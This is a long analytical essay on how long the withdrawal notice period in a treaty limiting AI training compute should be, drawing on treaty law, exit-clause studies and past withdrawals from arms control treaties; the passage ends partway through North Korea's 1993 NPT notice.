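# How Long Should Notice of Withdrawal from an AI Treaty Be?

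## What a notice period is and what binds a state while it runs

Most treaties contain a clause that lets a state leave. The state gives formal notice, and its exit usually takes effect months later, most often after six or twelve. The time in between is the notice period, and until it ends the state is still bound by everything it promised when it joined.

The length of the notice period matters a good deal when a treaty limits the training of AI models. Suppose a few dozen states have agreed that nobody on their territory may train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and one of them notifies the others that it is leaving. If the exit clause requires three months' notice, the departing state must wait three months before it may start training a larger model. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have published drafts, and anyone who drafts one has to decide how long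 the notice period should be.

A United Nations handbook on the closing clauses of treaties uses "withdrawal" and "denunciation" interchangeably for a state's one-sided act of ending its own duties while the treaty continues for everyone else. The state needs nobody's permission, as the law professor Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties*. Unlike a state that simply breaks the rules, it has acted lawfully and in public, and it faces different penalties and a different kind of damage to its reputation.

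A withdrawing state sends its notice to the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty and passes on messages about it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that supplies general rules where a treaty has none of its own, the state has given notice once the depositary receives it, but the other parties count as having received it only when the depositary tells them. The International Law Commission, the body of jurists that drafted the convention, had heard of cases in which this took weeks, according to the commentary that the United Nations published with the draft. Exit clauses commonly run from the depositary's receipt, so any delay leaves the other parties less time before the withdrawal takes effect. A two-week delay hardly matters if the notice period is a year, but it uses up about 15 percent of a three-month period. The convention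 banning anti-personnel mines addresses this by requiring the departing state to notify every other party as well as the depositary.

A speech does not start the notice period. The Commission knew that governments sometimes announce in a tense moment that they are finished with a treaty, so it insisted on a formal written instrument, normally signed by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. This can give the other parties more warning than the clause requires, because politicians tend to announce a withdrawal before they formally file it.

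A lock-in period is an initial span, often of some years, during which a state may not give notice or may not complete its exit. It then lapses, whereas a notice period applies to every exit for as long as the treaty lasts. Some treaties also bind a state to certain duties after it has left, as many investment treaties do for ten to twenty years. Negotiators seem to use notice periods and lock-ins for different problems. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) cites research finding that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties where each party would gain by cheating while the rest comply, and lock-ins tend to be longer where governments mainly worry that they will later change their own minds. A limit on AI training has a severe form of the cheating problem.

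### The Vienna Convention's rules on leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. So if the negotiators wrote an exit clause, the notice period is whatever that clause specifies. A state that ignores the clause's conditions remains a party, as Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties*, and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations.

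If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. The Commission based this period on existing treaties. Six months was mostly the rule in treaties that came up for renewal at fixed dates, twelve was more usual in treaties of indefinite length, and a few had no notice period. The Commission said in the United Nations commentary that it chose the longer period to protect the other parties. The default therefore reflects common practice and caution rather than an estimate of how long the parties to a particular treaty would need, and an AI treaty should not adopt it as though it were such an estimate.

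Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the Commission on the subject in 1963, tried to list which treaties imply a right to leave "by their nature" and which do not. His lists, which Helfer reproduces, put treaties for technical co-operation in scientific matters among those a state could leave and disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. A treaty limiting AI training could plausibly go on either list. The lists divided the Commission and the states that negotiated the convention. Their compromise makes the answer depend on intentions and circumstances, with the burden of proof on the state that wants to leave, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* explains.

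Attempts to leave treaties that have no exit clause have had uneven results. When North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General took the view that it could leave only if every other party agreed. Denmark, for one, refused. North Korea apparently gave way, and three years later it submitted an overdue report under the covenant. The United States, however, announced that it was leaving a protocol on consular disputes and seems to have meant its exit to take effect at once, without twelve months' notice.

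Many treaties have no withdrawal clause. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of a sample of international agreements, and an earlier study by Koremenos and Allison Nau found none in more than half of the security agreements it covered. Leaving the clause out of an AI treaty would be an unreliable way to hold every state in. The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, has never ratified the Vienna Convention, so the rule in Article 56 applies to it only if the rule has become part of customary law, the unwritten law that states accept through their practice. Helfer calls that an open question, and an express clause avoids the dispute.

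Article 65 applies when a state relies instead on a ground in general law, such as another party's breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. The state must tell the other parties what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if no party objects. If one does, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, either side can take most such disputes to a conciliation commission, which has a further year to report once its members are in place. A contested claim can take well over two years, and the commission's report is not binding. A state that can withdraw under an ordinary exit clause will generally prefer to do so.

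Under Article 68, a state may also revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, without the other parties' consent. Several governments questioned this rule when they commented on the draft. Their concern is understandable, since the other parties may have spent months and considerable money adjusting to a withdrawal that never happens. The Commission accepted that one purpose of notice is to let them adjust, but it thought the case for encouraging a change of mind was stronger. It added that parties who know a notice can be revoked will allow for that in their preparations. Negotiators can write a stricter rule where the subject calls for one.

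Under Article 70, a state's duty to perform the treaty ends only when its withdrawal takes effect. Rights and duties that arose before then survive, and the state remains responsible for earlier violations. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, for example, the Inter-American Commission kept hearing complaints about what the state had done before its exit took effect. A state also remains bound by any duties it owes under customary law, but a limit on AI training would probably have no basis in custom, at least in its early years, so a state that left would be free of the limit altogether.

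Every duty continues until the withdrawal takes effect. Helfer stresses that this applies to all parties, including the one leaving. Under an AI treaty, the departing state would still have to keep its training runs under the limit, admit inspectors and file its reports. Training a model over the limit in the last week of the notice period would violate the treaty just as much as doing so years earlier.

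The other parties also stay bound during the notice period, and a rival's coming departure does not by itself entitle them to begin a large training run. To gain that freedom they must normally give notice themselves, and a state that waits two months to do so will be free two months after the rival. The departing state's duties continue in full, but they extend only to what the treaty's text covers. If the treaty limits training but not buying chips or building data centres, the departing state may spend the whole notice period buying and building.

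### Four jobs for a notice period

A notice period can do four jobs, and they do not all call for the same length.

A notice period can give the departing state time to reconsider. Governments fall, courts intervene, and the drawbacks of leaving become clearer as the date approaches. South Africa and the Gambia both gave notice that they would leave the International Criminal Court and then revoked it, as Helfer notes. Letting a state revoke its notice freely makes it easier to change course. How much time a state needs to reconsider depends mostly on domestic politics, and hardly at all on the subject of the treaty.

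A notice period can give the parties time to bargain. A notice of withdrawal is sometimes an opening offer, and the fixed date gives the talks a deadline. The United States used its departures from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press both bodies to change, and later rejoined them. Whether such pressure is welcome depends on which state is applying it and what it wants. A notice period leaves room for honest renegotiation, but it also gives a powerful state a convenient way to threaten the other parties, particularly if it can revoke its notice on the last day without penalty.

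A notice period can give the other parties time to prepare. Under an AI treaty, they might restrict chip sales to the departing state, protect their own models against theft, or decide whether to leave as well. The time needed for this depends on how fast governments can notice, decide and act.

A notice period can also stop a state from leaving a treaty and breaking its rules the next day. According to Helfer, a main effect of notice is to discourage states from quitting only to do at once what they had promised not to do. But notice only postpones the forbidden act. The delay matters a lot if the departing state was counting on surprise or a lead of a few months, and much less if the state can lawfully get everything ready in the meantime and start as soon as the period ends.

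Helfer's account of exit clauses suggests that a longer notice period is not always better. For a government that cannot foresee how a treaty will turn out, the right to leave is a kind of insurance, and more states will join, and accept deeper commitments, if they have it. When exit is too easy, states leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners commit less to a treaty they do not trust. When it is too hard, some states never sign, and others stay in and cheat. For a treaty on AI training, secret cheating is worse than open withdrawal, because after a withdrawal the other parties at least know where to look. Koremenos likewise treats the notice period as one of the details that let states keep a right of exit without inviting opportunism.

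### The supreme-interests clause

The typical notice of withdrawal is a formal letter of two or three paragraphs. Most exit clauses don't require it to give reasons, but arms control treaties are the main exception. Their usual formula, which appears in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized its supreme interests". The notice must describe those events. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause.

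The condition is met when the departing state itself decides that its interests are in danger, so the test is less demanding than it would be if someone else applied it. The clause gives the other parties no power to reject that decision. They can call the reasons weak or dishonest and impose political consequences, but the exit still takes effect on schedule.

Negotiators have an understandable motive for writing the clause this way, since few governments would join a treaty that touches their security if a foreign panel could rule that the danger was not serious enough. The duty to state reasons is still useful because it gives the other parties something definite to answer, and perhaps to remedy, before the notice period ends. But it is a weak barrier to exit. A party to an AI treaty could cite a large training programme in a state that never joined, or suspicions about a rival's data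 centres, and no other party could overrule it. Under a clause of this type, the length of the notice period is almost the only constraint on a state that wants to leave.

### What an AI treaty would limit

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data and gradually adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. The total for a run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

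A compute cap is a treaty limit on the total computation that may go into a model. The cap alone does not determine how many weeks a forbidden run would take, which also depends on the number of chips. With 100,000 of the same chips, the run in the example would finish in ten days.

Frontier development is the training, or further training, of models at least as capable as the best that now exist. It only partly overlaps with what a compute cap forbids, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation over time. The definition includes further training because a developer can often improve an existing model with far less computation than it took to create it, so a departing state that already has a strong model need not train a new one.

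## How long existing treaties make a state wait

Major treaties require a state to give between three months' and two years' notice before it leaves, and the weapons treaties are mostly at the short end of that range. The table lists sixteen exit clauses by length of notice. If it shows no lock-in period for a treaty, a state may give notice as soon as it has joined.

| Treaty | Article | Notice period | Lock-in | Who receives the notice | Must the state give reasons? |
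|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | IV | 3 months | None | All other parties | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (1968) | X | 3 months | None | All other parties; UN Security Council | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | XIII | 3 months | None | All other parties; UN Security Council | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | XVI | 90 days | None | All other parties; its Executive Council; depositary; UN Security Council | Yes |
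| New START (2010) | XIV | 3 months | None | The other party | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 35 | 3 months, then until the first of the next month | None | Secretary General of the Council of Europe | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | XV | 6 months | None | The other party | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | IX | 6 months | None | All other parties; its Executive Council; depositary; UN Security Council | Yes |
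| Anti-personnel mine convention (1997) | 20 | 6 months, longer in wartime | None | All other parties; depositary; UN Security Council | Yes |
| North Atlantic Treaty, NATO (1949) | 13 | 1 year | 20 years from the treaty's entry into force | US government | No |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | XVI | 1 year | 1 year from the treaty's entry into force | The depositary governments | No |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) | 127 | 1 year | None | UN Secretary-General | No |
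| Paris Agreement (2015) | 28 | 1 year | 3 years from entry into force for the state concerned | UN Secretary-General | No |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | 17 | 12 months, longer in wartime | None | UN Secretary-General | Yes |
| Treaty on European Union (exit clause since 2009) | 50 | Up to 2 years, extendable | None | European Council | No |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | XXIII | 2 years | No exit before 31 December 1936 | US government | No |

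The arms control treaties that require three months' notice have closely related withdrawal clauses. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up all nuclear tests except those underground, contains an early version of the supreme-interests clause. Five years later, the negotiators of the NPT, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, kept the formula and the three months. They added that a departing state must notify the UN Security Council and describe the extraordinary events that led it to leave. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly the same wording. By 1993 the list of recipients had grown to four, according to the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Over thirty years, negotiators changed who must be notified and what the state must explain, but they hardly changed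 the notice period. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, also required three months.

The nuclear ban treaty uses the supreme-interests formula too, but with twelve months' notice. If the departing state is in an armed conflict when the twelve months run out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. The mine convention has a similar rule. Both rules follow an older one in the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims. Helfer notes that under those conventions, a withdrawal announced during a conflict has no effect until peace returns.

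Unlike the periods in the other treaties, the two years in Article 50 of the EU treaty are the time allowed for negotiating the terms of departure. A state can leave sooner if its withdrawal agreement with the Union takes effect before then, or later if all the governments consent to an extension. Drafters of an AI treaty should be careful about citing Article 50 as a precedent for two years' notice, because it does not guarantee the remaining members two years of warning.

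The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the obvious precedent by subject, but a weak one. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a notice received on 10 January takes effect on 1 May. The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime uses the same formula, which looks like standard wording. The AI convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't cap the size of a training run, so leaving it quickly gives a state no head start over the others.

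The recipient of a withdrawal notice determines when the notice period starts. Under the Rome Statute and the Paris Agreement, the period runs from the day the UN Secretary-General receives the notice, which gives one date that everyone can check. The NPT requires three months' notice to "all other Parties", now about 190, and has no single official whose receipt starts the period. The parties could therefore disagree about the starting date.

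### Lock-ins and the Paris Agreement's four years

Leaving the Paris Agreement takes the often-cited four years only if a state wants to leave as soon as it has joined.

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016. Article 28 lets a state give notice of withdrawal at any time after the agreement has been in force for that state for three years. The first parties, including the United States, could therefore give notice from 4 November 2019. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the Secretary-General receives the notice, so the earliest possible exit was 4 November 2020, the day the United States left. President Trump had announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017 (Huikuri and Shim 2024, *Never Let Me Go*). The United States thus waited about 41 months from announcement to exit: 29 months for the three-year lock-in to end and 12 months for the notice period.

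Under the Paris Agreement, a state that has been a party for three years can withdraw on one year's notice. The United States rejoined in February 2021, which started a new three-year period. That period had ended by the time it gave notice again in January 2025, so its second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

The United States also had a quicker way out the first time. Helfer points out that under Article 28, a state that leaves the parent treaty, the 1992 framework convention on climate change, counts as having left the Paris Agreement too. The convention also requires a year's notice, but its lock-in had expired long before. If the United States had given notice in June 2017, it would have been out of both by the middle of 2018. The government chose not to use that route, so the four-year wait applied.

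A lock-in can start when each state joins or when the treaty itself enters into force. The Paris Agreement's three-year lock-in starts when each state joins, so a country that joins in 2030 cannot give notice until 2033. The North Atlantic Treaty's twenty-year lock-in started when the treaty entered into force in 1949 and ended in 1969, so Finland, which joined in 2023, could have given notice the next day. The Outer Space Treaty's one-year lock-in also ran from entry into force and ended for all states in 1968. In an AI treaty meant to add countries over time, a lock-in of the NATO kind would keep the founders from giving notice early, but any country that joined after it expired could give notice immediately.

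A second choice is whether the lock-in bars a state from giving notice or only from leaving. The Paris Agreement bars notice, so its one-year notice period can start only after the three-year lock-in. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, could not end before 31 December 1936, but its two-year notice period could run during the lock-in. A government that gave notice by the end of 1934 could therefore end the treaty as soon as the lock-in expired. If the Paris Agreement had done the same, the United States could have left on 4 November 2019, a year earlier than it did.

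The Makkah defence pact of 2026 combines a ten-year lock-in with three months' notice. It is a much firmer commitment than the Paris Agreement for the first decade but a looser one afterwards, when parties get only three months' warning of a withdrawal, compared with a year under Paris.

Huikuri and Shim measure the first half of this comparison with the "effective commitment period", the time a treaty would continue to bind a state that tried to leave the day after ratifying. It is about four years for a party to the Paris Agreement and at least ten for a party to the Makkah pact. But the measure only describes a state's position on its first day. A state could decide to resume large training runs as late as the fifteenth year of an AI treaty, long after a lock-in of ordinary length had expired.

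### What surveys of treaties found

Barbara Koremenos's theory links notice periods to the temptation to cheat, which she calls an enforcement problem. A fishing quota is a typical case. A state that must announce its departure well in advance loses the advantage of surprise, so she predicts longer notice in treaties with this problem. She predicts longer lock-ins for commitment problems, in which a government doubts that it or its successor will stick to a policy.

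Koremenos and Nau (2010) ran the main test in *Exit, No Exit*. They drew a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of treaties. Sixty percent had an exit clause, which left about 86 agreements whose exit terms they could compare, 24 of them environmental. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that the data supported both predictions.

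A random sample is much better evidence than a list of famous treaties like the one in the table, which leaves out nearly everything that governments sign. But most agreements in the sample are bilateral, and a bilateral treaty ends when one party leaves, so there are no remaining members who must go on complying. More than half of the security agreements had no exit clause, so they could not be used to compare notice periods. The finding may well hold for treaties in general and still be a poor guide to arms control treaties, which a limit on AI training most resembles.

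It is also somewhat uncertain how common exit clauses are, because the figure evidently depends on which treaties a researcher counts. An older survey that Helfer cites found them in nearly 90 percent of treaties registered with the UN between 1967 and 1971. The 70 percent figure given earlier comes from Koremenos's later and larger sample, which Huikuri and Shim put at 234 agreements.

Environmental treaties are a useful check on the theory that a strong temptation to cheat regularly leads negotiators to choose long notice, since they have many parties and each is tempted to let others bear the cost. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) records the notice periods in 619 environmental agreements with three or more parties. About 34 percent required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter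 required less, and around 36 percent gave no period. Only about 2 percent, or a dozen or so treaties, required more than twelve months, which is fewer than the theory would predict. Twelve months seems to act as a customary ceiling, perhaps because it is also the default in the Vienna Convention.

Peacock and colleagues then asked whether the notice period affects a state's willingness to sign. They used a statistical model in which states sign treaties one at a time and each decision can depend on what the state and its neighbours have already signed. The model also accounted for each treaty's subject, strictness and popularity. The comparison group was treaties with exactly twelve months' notice.

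For 2004 to 2014, one version of the model estimated that the odds of a state signing were more than ten times as high for a treaty with over twelve months' notice as for a treaty with exactly twelve. The other version estimated that they were 7.6 times as high. Odds are not the same as probabilities. If a state had a 5 percent chance of signing a given twelve-month treaty, the first estimate would raise the chance to about 36 percent for an otherwise similar treaty with longer notice. The model's coefficients also imply that the odds of signing a treaty with under twelve months' notice were roughly a sixth of those for a twelve-month treaty.

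This result seems to support a long notice period in an AI treaty, because it contradicts the worry that long notice deters states from joining. But when Peacock and colleagues ran the model on 1994 to 2004, they found that states were instead significantly less likely to sign treaties with more than twelve months' notice. They conclude that the effect changed over time. A simpler explanation is that the estimate rests on about a dozen treaties, so a couple of popular agreements in one decade and a couple of unpopular ones in the other could produce both results. The study is weak evidence that long notice attracts states and somewhat better evidence that it does not reliably deter them.

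Two of its other results may be more useful to a drafter. First, states preferred notice periods they already knew. When the number of treaties a state had signed with a particular period rose from one to four, its odds of signing another with the same period roughly doubled. Peacock and colleagues suggest that the same officials advise on one treaty after another and grow comfortable with clauses they have approved before. That would favour six or twelve months over an unusual period such as nine, if the preference carries over to a treaty with such high stakes. They expect governments to deliberate more in such cases. Second, a state's odds of signing a treaty were about a seventh as high if the treaty allowed sanctions for non-compliance. Governments seem to mind the prospect of sanctions a good deal, and may accept a few extra months of notice more readily.

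Huikuri and Shim also challenge the theory. They coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, in which governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly. All of these treaties address much the same problem, so under the theory their exit clauses should be similar. Instead, some allow exit at any time, others only after an initial term of five years to several decades, and the strictest only during a set window, after which the treaty renews itself. Democracies that exported capital obtained longer commitments from less democratic partners, presumably because they trusted those partners' promises less, and kept exit easier with democratic partners. Huikuri and Shim found no such pattern when the exporter was an autocracy.

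A democratic exporter wants to hold its partner to the treaty while staying free to change its own policy after an election, but the exit clause binds both sides. In a bilateral treaty, it can adjust the terms to suit each partner. A treaty on AI training with dozens of parties would normally have one exit clause for everyone, so a government that demanded two years' notice from a rival it distrusted would have to give two years' notice itself.

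### Why arms control treaties have short periods

Arms control has a severe enforcement problem because a state that secretly builds missiles while its rival complies may gain a decisive advantage, far more than a state gains by overfishing. Under the theory, notice periods should therefore be very long, but the most common one for arms control treaties in the table is three months. Several factors probably contribute to this difference, and not all of them apply to AI.

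A government that sincerely believes its survival is in danger will not wait long, whatever it has signed. Negotiators know this about their own governments as well as others. A state that breaks a twelve-month notice clause by leaving after two months gives less warning than one that observes a three-month clause. The problem is nearly explicit in the supreme-interests formula, which permits withdrawal only in an emergency. A treaty limiting AI training would have the same problem if governments came to see AI as central to their security.

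The remaining parties also have an interest in short notice. They stay bound while a rival's notice runs, and they may need to leave themselves, for instance because they have caught another party cheating or because an outsider has begun to arm. A government negotiating an arms treaty can't tell whether a long notice period will one day protect it when another state leaves or trap it when it needs to leave.

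Arms treaties also depend on other means to deter cheating. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos found that 63 percent of the disarmament agreements in the sample gave an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Formal punishment clauses are less common in security agreements than in economic ones. Koremenos (2014) cites the NPT as a leading example of a treaty whose negotiators deliberately left out punishment, and argues that states can rely on informal punishment instead. If inspectors are likely to catch a violation, and powerful states are likely to respond whether or not the treaty requires it, the treaty depends less on its notice period to deter cheating. Whether an AI treaty could rely on these other deterrents depends on how well inspectors could detect a forbidden training run.

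Some older treaties may have needed only three or six months' notice because the weapons themselves took much longer to build. In 1972 a nationwide missile defence took years to build and needed huge radars that satellites could see. A non-nuclear state that left the NPT would, in most cases, still have had to produce the material for a bomb. This explanation fits the test-ban treaties less well, because a state with a device and a test site ready could explode a bomb as soon as its three months' notice ended. Frontier AI may be closer to the test-ban case, because a departing state that already has the chips, data centres and staff needs only to start the training run.

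Power probably also affects the length of notice. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that states consider expected shifts in power when they design a treaty, and that a state which expects to grow stronger will want easy exit so that it can renegotiate later on better terms. The states with the most weapons have dominated the drafting of most arms treaties. The nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, covers many of the same subjects as the NPT but requires a year's notice, four times as long. Its members had given up little that they would want back quickly, so a year's notice was almost no burden to them. The governments that an AI treaty would most need as members are also the most likely to expect their position to improve, and Meyer's argument suggests that they will press for a short notice period.

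Finally, later treaties copied the wording of the 1963 clause, including its three-month notice period. Arms control officials may have the same familiarity that Peacock and colleagues found among environmental officials. To the extent that drafters keep the three-month period out of habit, its use is not evidence that three months is enough.

Great powers accepted a longer period in the Washington Naval Treaty, which required two years' notice. Its five members were the leading naval powers of the day, and each had an obvious motive to cheat. A battleship took about three years to build, so a rival that began to prepare when it received the notice would not be far behind. The exit clause also required all the parties to meet within a year of any notice, and one party's withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone, so no member stayed bound after a rival had left.

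The negotiators made the two years tolerable by providing separately for emergencies. Under Article XXI, a party that thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call a conference to reconsider the treaty. Under Article XXII, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations while the fighting lasted. The later arms control treaties in the table deal with emergencies in the withdrawal clause itself, so the notice period has to be short. An AI treaty that dealt with emergencies elsewhere in its text could set a longer notice period for ordinary withdrawals, although every such provision also gives a state another way to escape the limit.

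## What states did during the notice period of arms treaties

Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934 and spent the next two years designing the largest battleships ever built. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns but did not prohibit designing larger ones. Most governments that have left arms treaties since then have also used the notice period to prepare for the banned act and waited until the period ended to carry it out, though North Korea did not accept that it had to wait.

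| Departing state and treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect | A conspicuous later step | Time after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 | Keel-laying of the battleship *Yamato*, 4 November 1937 | 10 months |
| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Ground-breaking for interceptor silos, 15 June 2002 | 2 days |
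| North Korea, NPT | 12 March 1993, revived 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003 by its own count, 10 April 2003 by the usual one | First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | About 3½ years |
| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Test of a ground-launched cruise missile, 18 August 2019 | 16 days |
| Finland, mine convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Plan to buy a million mines, October 2026 | 9 months |
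| Poland, mine convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Consultations with mine manufacturers, 2026 | Within the year |

### Banned acts and permitted preparation

Japan's naval staff had asked for studies of a battleship with 18-inch guns in October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice. Designers finished the first of some two dozen versions in March 1935 and were still revising the plans early in 1937. Shipbuilders laid the *Yamato*'s keel that November, and the ship entered service in December 1941 at more than 60,000 tons. The treaty applied to ships that navies built or bought, so the design work did not break it. Since the design took more than two years anyway, Japan probably lost very little by having to wait.

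The other naval powers did gain something from the warning, mainly because the treaty ended for all of them on the same day. Britain used the two years to design new battleships. Its shipyards laid the keels of the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day they lawfully could, ten months before Japan started the *Yamato*. The *King George V* joined the fleet a year before the *Yamato* did. The two years would have helped Britain much less if the treaty had still bound it after Japan left.

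But Japan did not disclose in its notice what it meant to build. Britain had to order its guns before it knew whether Japan would accept a proposed new limit of 14 inches. It chose 14-inch guns and had to keep them when Japan refused. The United States, which started later, had time to switch to 16-inch guns. Neither navy knew the real size of the *Yamato*'s guns when the war in the Pacific began. The remaining parties to an AI treaty would have a similar problem if the departing state only had to send them a letter, because they would also need to know how many chips it had and what it planned to train.

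The United States left the ABM Treaty, which barred it from building a missile defence for its whole territory, on a much tighter schedule. President Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the Arms Control Association reported that preparatory work at Fort Greely, an interceptor missile site in Alaska, had begun that year. On 16 April 2002, four months into the notice period, Boeing awarded Bechtel a contract of about $60 million to build the silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*. Work was to start in mid-June. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Prepares to Shake Off ABM Treaty* (2002) reported that in May Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, head of the Missile Defense Agency, gave the date as 14 June, the day after the withdrawal was to take effect. Bush confirmed on 13 June that it had done so, in the White House's *Statement by the President*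 (2002), and Kadish attended the ground-breaking two days later.

It is debatable whether the United States had to wait to build the silos. A missile defence spokesman told VOA that construction could not start before the formal withdrawal. The Arms Control Association thought the treaty would have allowed the site if the United States had used it strictly for testing. The government acted as though the treaty allowed it to hire a contractor before withdrawal but not to start digging.

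The six months probably delayed the programme very little. Outdoor construction in that part of Alaska is largely summer work, and the notice period ran through the winter. In December 2002 Bush announced that the Pentagon would try to deploy ten interceptors in 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*. The first went into a silo at Fort Greely in July 2004, two years after the exit.

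The United States did much the same with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which it and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of testing such a missile since the mid-2000s, which Russia denied. On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia sixty days to comply (Martinez 2018, *The U.S. threatened to withdraw from a major nuclear arms treaty*). The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and suspended its own obligations at the same time, so it did not consider itself bound during the six-month notice period. It still waited until it had left the treaty to test a missile the treaty banned. In March the Pentagon said it would test a ground-launched cruise missile in August, and on 18 August it fired one from an island off California.

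The Pentagon could test so soon because the missile was a version of the Tomahawk, which American warships had carried for decades. The INF Treaty covered only missiles launched from land, so engineers needed only to fire a proven weapon from a launcher on the ground. Fielding it took longer, and the US Army did not receive its first battery of launchers for land-based Tomahawks until late 2022. A country that withdrew from a compute cap could also move quickly, because it could train a new model on many of the chips that run existing models for ordinary customers.

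The notice period therefore delays a departing state by less than its full length suggests. Suppose a state must give six months' notice and needs five months of preparation before it can do the banned act. It loses one month if the treaty lets it prepare during the notice period, and all six if the treaty bans the preparation as well. Where preparation is allowed, a state that needs longer than the notice period to prepare loses no time, provided it gives notice on the day it starts.

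These few exits are not a fair sample of how states treat arms agreements. Trevor Findlay, who headed an organisation that monitors treaties, told RFE/RL (2001) that staying in a treaty without fully complying was much more common than leaving. The table also omits states that cheated in secret and any that considered leaving but decided the notice period made it pointless.

### A treaty that banned preparation as well

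The mine convention bans parties from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring mines, as well as laying them, and requires them to destroy their existing stock within four years. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026. Poland was the last of the five to leave, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) gives the date of its exit as 20 February 2026. The five governments had announced their plans in March and April 2025, so the other parties had at least nine months' warning of each exit.

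None of the five had a large stock of mines ready to use the next day. Finland had destroyed about a million after joining the convention in 2012. In July 2025, Finnish and Lithuanian officials were already talking about starting domestic production in 2026. But in October 2026, nine months after its exit, Finland was still only moving to restart production (Newdick, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, 2026). It planned to buy a million mines for €100 million (Militarnyi, *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million*, 2026). *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026) puts full operational capability at the end of 2027. After its exit, Poland was consulting companies about contracts for millions of mines (Geekweek, *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z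 Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*).

Finland expects to need almost two years after its exit to be fully equipped with mines. The United States needed about as long to put its first missile interceptor into a silo, though an interceptor is far more complex than a mine that costs about €100. The ban on producing and stockpiling mines is probably one reason Finland needs so long, because it had no stock and no suppliers when it left. Peacetime purchasing is also slow, and none of the five governments was fighting a war. A country under attack could no doubt have improvised mines within weeks.

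Even so, the rules Finland was under as a member have delayed it for longer than the six months' notice did. Drafters of an AI treaty could aim for the same effect by limiting the number of chips or the size of data centres as well as training runs. They could hardly ban chips and data centres as completely as mines, since almost every country wants them for ordinary purposes.

### North Korea's one day of notice

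North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, concluded that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused their request to see other sites, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it called the inspectors' bias. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) notes that North Korea did not offer to admit inspectors during the notice period. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

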